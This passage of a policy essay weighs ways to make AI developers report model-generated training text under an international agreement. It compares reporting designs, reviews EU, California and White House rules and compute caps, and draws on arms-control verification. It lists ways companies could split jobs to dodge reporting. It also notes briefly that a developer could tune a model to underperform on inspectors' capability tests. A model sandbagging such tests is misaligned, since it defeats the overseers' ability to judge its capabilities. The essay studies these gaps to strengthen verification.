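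Inspectors could use those days to make sure the logging worked, then rerun samples while the job was under way. They could also record hashes of the output before the company filtered it or mixed it with anything else. If they later found a large dataset that nobody had announced, the missing notice would itself be a violation, so they would not have to prove what the text was for.

The company could avoid the duty by dividing the job into six parts of about 83 billion tokens and calling each a separate dataset. It could also train on answers it has already delivered to customers, in which case it never plans to write a dataset and has nothing to announce. Companies would also object that rivals could learn from a notice when to expect the next model, and the authority would have to keep the notices secret.

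### The four results compared

The table shows what each design would record if the company reported honestly, and how well the design handles the properties of text that prevent a simple count from working.

| Design | Record of the example | Cheap text | Identical text for different purposes | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity bands | Site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Limits large datasets only | Purpose not needed | Cover new text only |
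| Text used in training | 100 billion tokens, used once | Small datasets count if the run is large enough | Training use is the purpose | Each user of a copy reports it |
| End-use statement | 500 billion tokens for own training | Buyers can split orders | Depends on the signer's word | Resale is invisible |
| Advance notice | 500 billion tokens, with dates | Companies can split jobs | Misses customer answers reused later | Later copies are invisible |

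Only the declaration of training use still works after someone has copied the text. It is weakest against undeclared training runs. A register of chips would make those runs harder to hide, so the two designs would work better together. Statements and notices are easier to evade, though they would give inspectors a reason to ask questions early.

### What the EU, California and the White House require

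The EU already requires a weak version of the declaration of training use. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training data. The form for this summary, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage of training. The company picks one of three ranges for the total amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

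In the section on synthetic data, the provider states whether it trained on the output of another AI model. If so, it gives the type of data and names the models that generated it, or describes them if they are not on the market. It does not have to give a quantity, so the company in the example would tick "yes" and name its own model whether it had used 5 million generated tokens or 5 trillion.

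The section also leaves out AI models that only clean or enrich data, such as by writing descriptions of images. This boundary is unclear for text, because when a model rewrites a web page in clearer prose, the developer could call the result either cleaned or generated data. Much of the generated text in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC consists of such rewrites.

The section can reveal little, as one completed form shows. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a family of open models trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. The institute ticked "yes" for synthetic data but did not name a model that generated it. It listed a later version of Nemotron-CC among its public datasets and described the dataset in terms of quality scoring and filtering. Because the institute is unusually open and publishes its datasets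 and code, an outsider could work out the share of generated text with some effort, but for a closed model outsiders would have only the form.

The European Commission designed the summary mainly to help people enforce copyright and data-protection rights, not to limit AI development. It made the ranges broad to protect trade secrets. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

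Compliance was poor before then. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models by that date. This is weak evidence about compliance since August, but it suggests that AI companies will not fill in such forms promptly until someone can fine them.

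California's law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is similar. Developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training datasets, including the number of data points, which they may give as a general range. They must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. The company's worked solutions would probably qualify if the company had started from a set of existing problems. Here too the answer is yes or no, though developers may explain why they needed synthetic data. The law sets no penalties of its own.

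The US federal government has instead chosen a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord has four layers of controls, including independent audits, and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

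These commitments cover how companies manage risk and do not include counting generated text. But the auditors, if given access to training records, could check a declaration of generated text much as a financial auditor checks sales figures. A company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor, however, whereas a factory has no say in which inspectors the OPCW sends.

### Reporting compute alone

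Some researchers would leave text out of a treaty and have governments report only computation. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes two thresholds, both initially based on the compute needed to develop a system. Developers above the lower threshold would have to follow safety regulations, and nobody could exceed the higher one. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training compute as an initial filter for models that may pose a high risk. It finds that proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, and that researchers disagree on whether to count compute used after the main training stage, including inference.

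There are good reasons for this view. Operations are the same everywhere, while tokens differ between models. Inspectors can count the chips needed for large amounts of compute, and nobody has to read a customer's medical questions to measure compute.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version of the idea. Developers could carry out training runs of up to 10^22 operations without telling anyone. Above that level, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans new training above 10^24 operations, which is less than the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to train V3. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23 operations.

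Whether the draft covers generated data depends on the size of the training run. Before a run above 10^22 operations, the developer must show inspectors all the training data, including any that a model wrote. The run may use only methods on an approved list. The draft counts data generation among the methods used to create leading models, so the inspectorate could apparently forbid it for these runs. But the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Generating a dataset does not adjust parameters, so the operations used to generate it do not count towards any of the limits.

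In the example, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as writing, so one pass over the 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations. The company would have to report the run and could carry it out with approval. Writing the 500 billion tokens took another 10^23 operations. If the draft's total included those operations, it would come to 1.6 × 10^23, and the run would be illegal.

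If the student model were smaller, the company would not have to report anything. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on the same text takes only 6 × 10^21 operations, which is below the reporting level, although generating the text took about 17 times as many. The draft requires data centres to declare their workloads, so inspectors might see the text generation there, but they would be looking for forbidden training, and the generation would look like permitted inference.

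The result also depends on how the company organises its work. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its attempts during training, so the operations spent on those attempts would arguably count. Those operations would not count if the company stored the same attempts and trained on them a week later.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They also warn that discovering how to make much better use of inference could seriously endanger the agreement.

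Supporters of compute-only reporting could close the gap by adding the operations spent on writing a dataset to the total for any model trained on it, as the preamble to the EU AI Act already does. Nobody would have to report token counts. Compute is a good unit for the report, but inspectors would still have to trace which dataset went into which model, and for that they would need something very like the declaration of training use. A developer might also not know how much compute went into text it had bought or downloaded. If it trained five models on one dataset, the treaty would have to say whether to count the dataset's compute once or five times.

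### Letting capability set the duty

Another view is that the duty to report should depend on what a model can do, as in the capability-based schedules discussed earlier. A trillion tokens of search summaries matter less than a billion tokens of expert reasoning, but any rule that counts tokens or operations treats them alike or ranks the summaries higher. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model. They use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before the model is trained.

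That objection is much weaker for generated text, because the model exists before the text does. An inspectorate could test the model before it wrote anything, then require its owner to declare any training on its output and give notice of large text-generation jobs. Owners of weaker models would have neither duty.

A developer could still undermine the testing by tuning its model to do badly on the inspectorate's tasks. Results also go out of date. A new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better, which is partly why the draft treaty provides for repeated tests. A test of the teacher model can't show how much the student will improve, because that depends on the filter and the student. Capability is a good way to decide who must report, but the report itself still has to include a quantity.

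### What imperfect reports are worth

Defenders of volume reports can point out that the chemical declarations are imperfect too. UK government guidance describes the OPCW's checks as a confidence-building measure that is also meant to deter violations. On this view, a token count could be useful even if it didn't detect a stolen dataset. After several years of reports, governments would know the normal rate of growth and could ask about a sudden jump. Companies would get used to keeping records, and national authorities would learn to read them before anything important depended on their doing it well.

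Scher and colleagues describe a similar start for their treaty. In one possible path, the United States and China would begin with limited declarations about chips and research. They would later exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as the location and capacity of data centres. They would also announce major training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after these steps. Capacity bands and advance notices would fit easily into the early stages.

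Reports that nobody can check may give false reassurance. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987 as a confidence-building measure, with no inspectors to verify them. The Soviet Union took part while running a very large secret weapons programme. A token count is almost impossible to check if the company does its own counting. A capacity band is easier to check because other governments can compare it with satellite images and chip sales.

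*Trust but Quantify*, a study from Uppsala University by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether governments design stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. It scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. The score combines six features: the number of checking mechanisms, how much access inspectors have, whether they are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, the treaty's provisions on satellites and other national means of surveillance, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The first two carry the most weight.

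Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, with many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, scored 36.5, above the average for the high-risk group. START I (58.7) and New START (56.8), nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow could each demand strict checks from the other, while treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks.

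The team produced the study at a two-day research event. Its scores depend on weights the team chose, though readers can change them in an online tool. The study measures the agreements' provisions, so it cannot show which checks caught or deterred anyone.

For AI, Wan and colleagues think that reporting duties and automatic triggers for the most advanced models are feasible, while deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to introduce and justify. That favours capacity bands and advance notices over a fully checked declaration of training use. It also conflicts slightly with their view that depth of access is one of the two features that matter most when cheating is likely. Their results for the nuclear treaties are more encouraging. The United States and China host most of the large AI providers, and each has reason to distrust the other's reports, so they might accept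 stricter checks in an agreement between themselves than a treaty with 193 members would contain.
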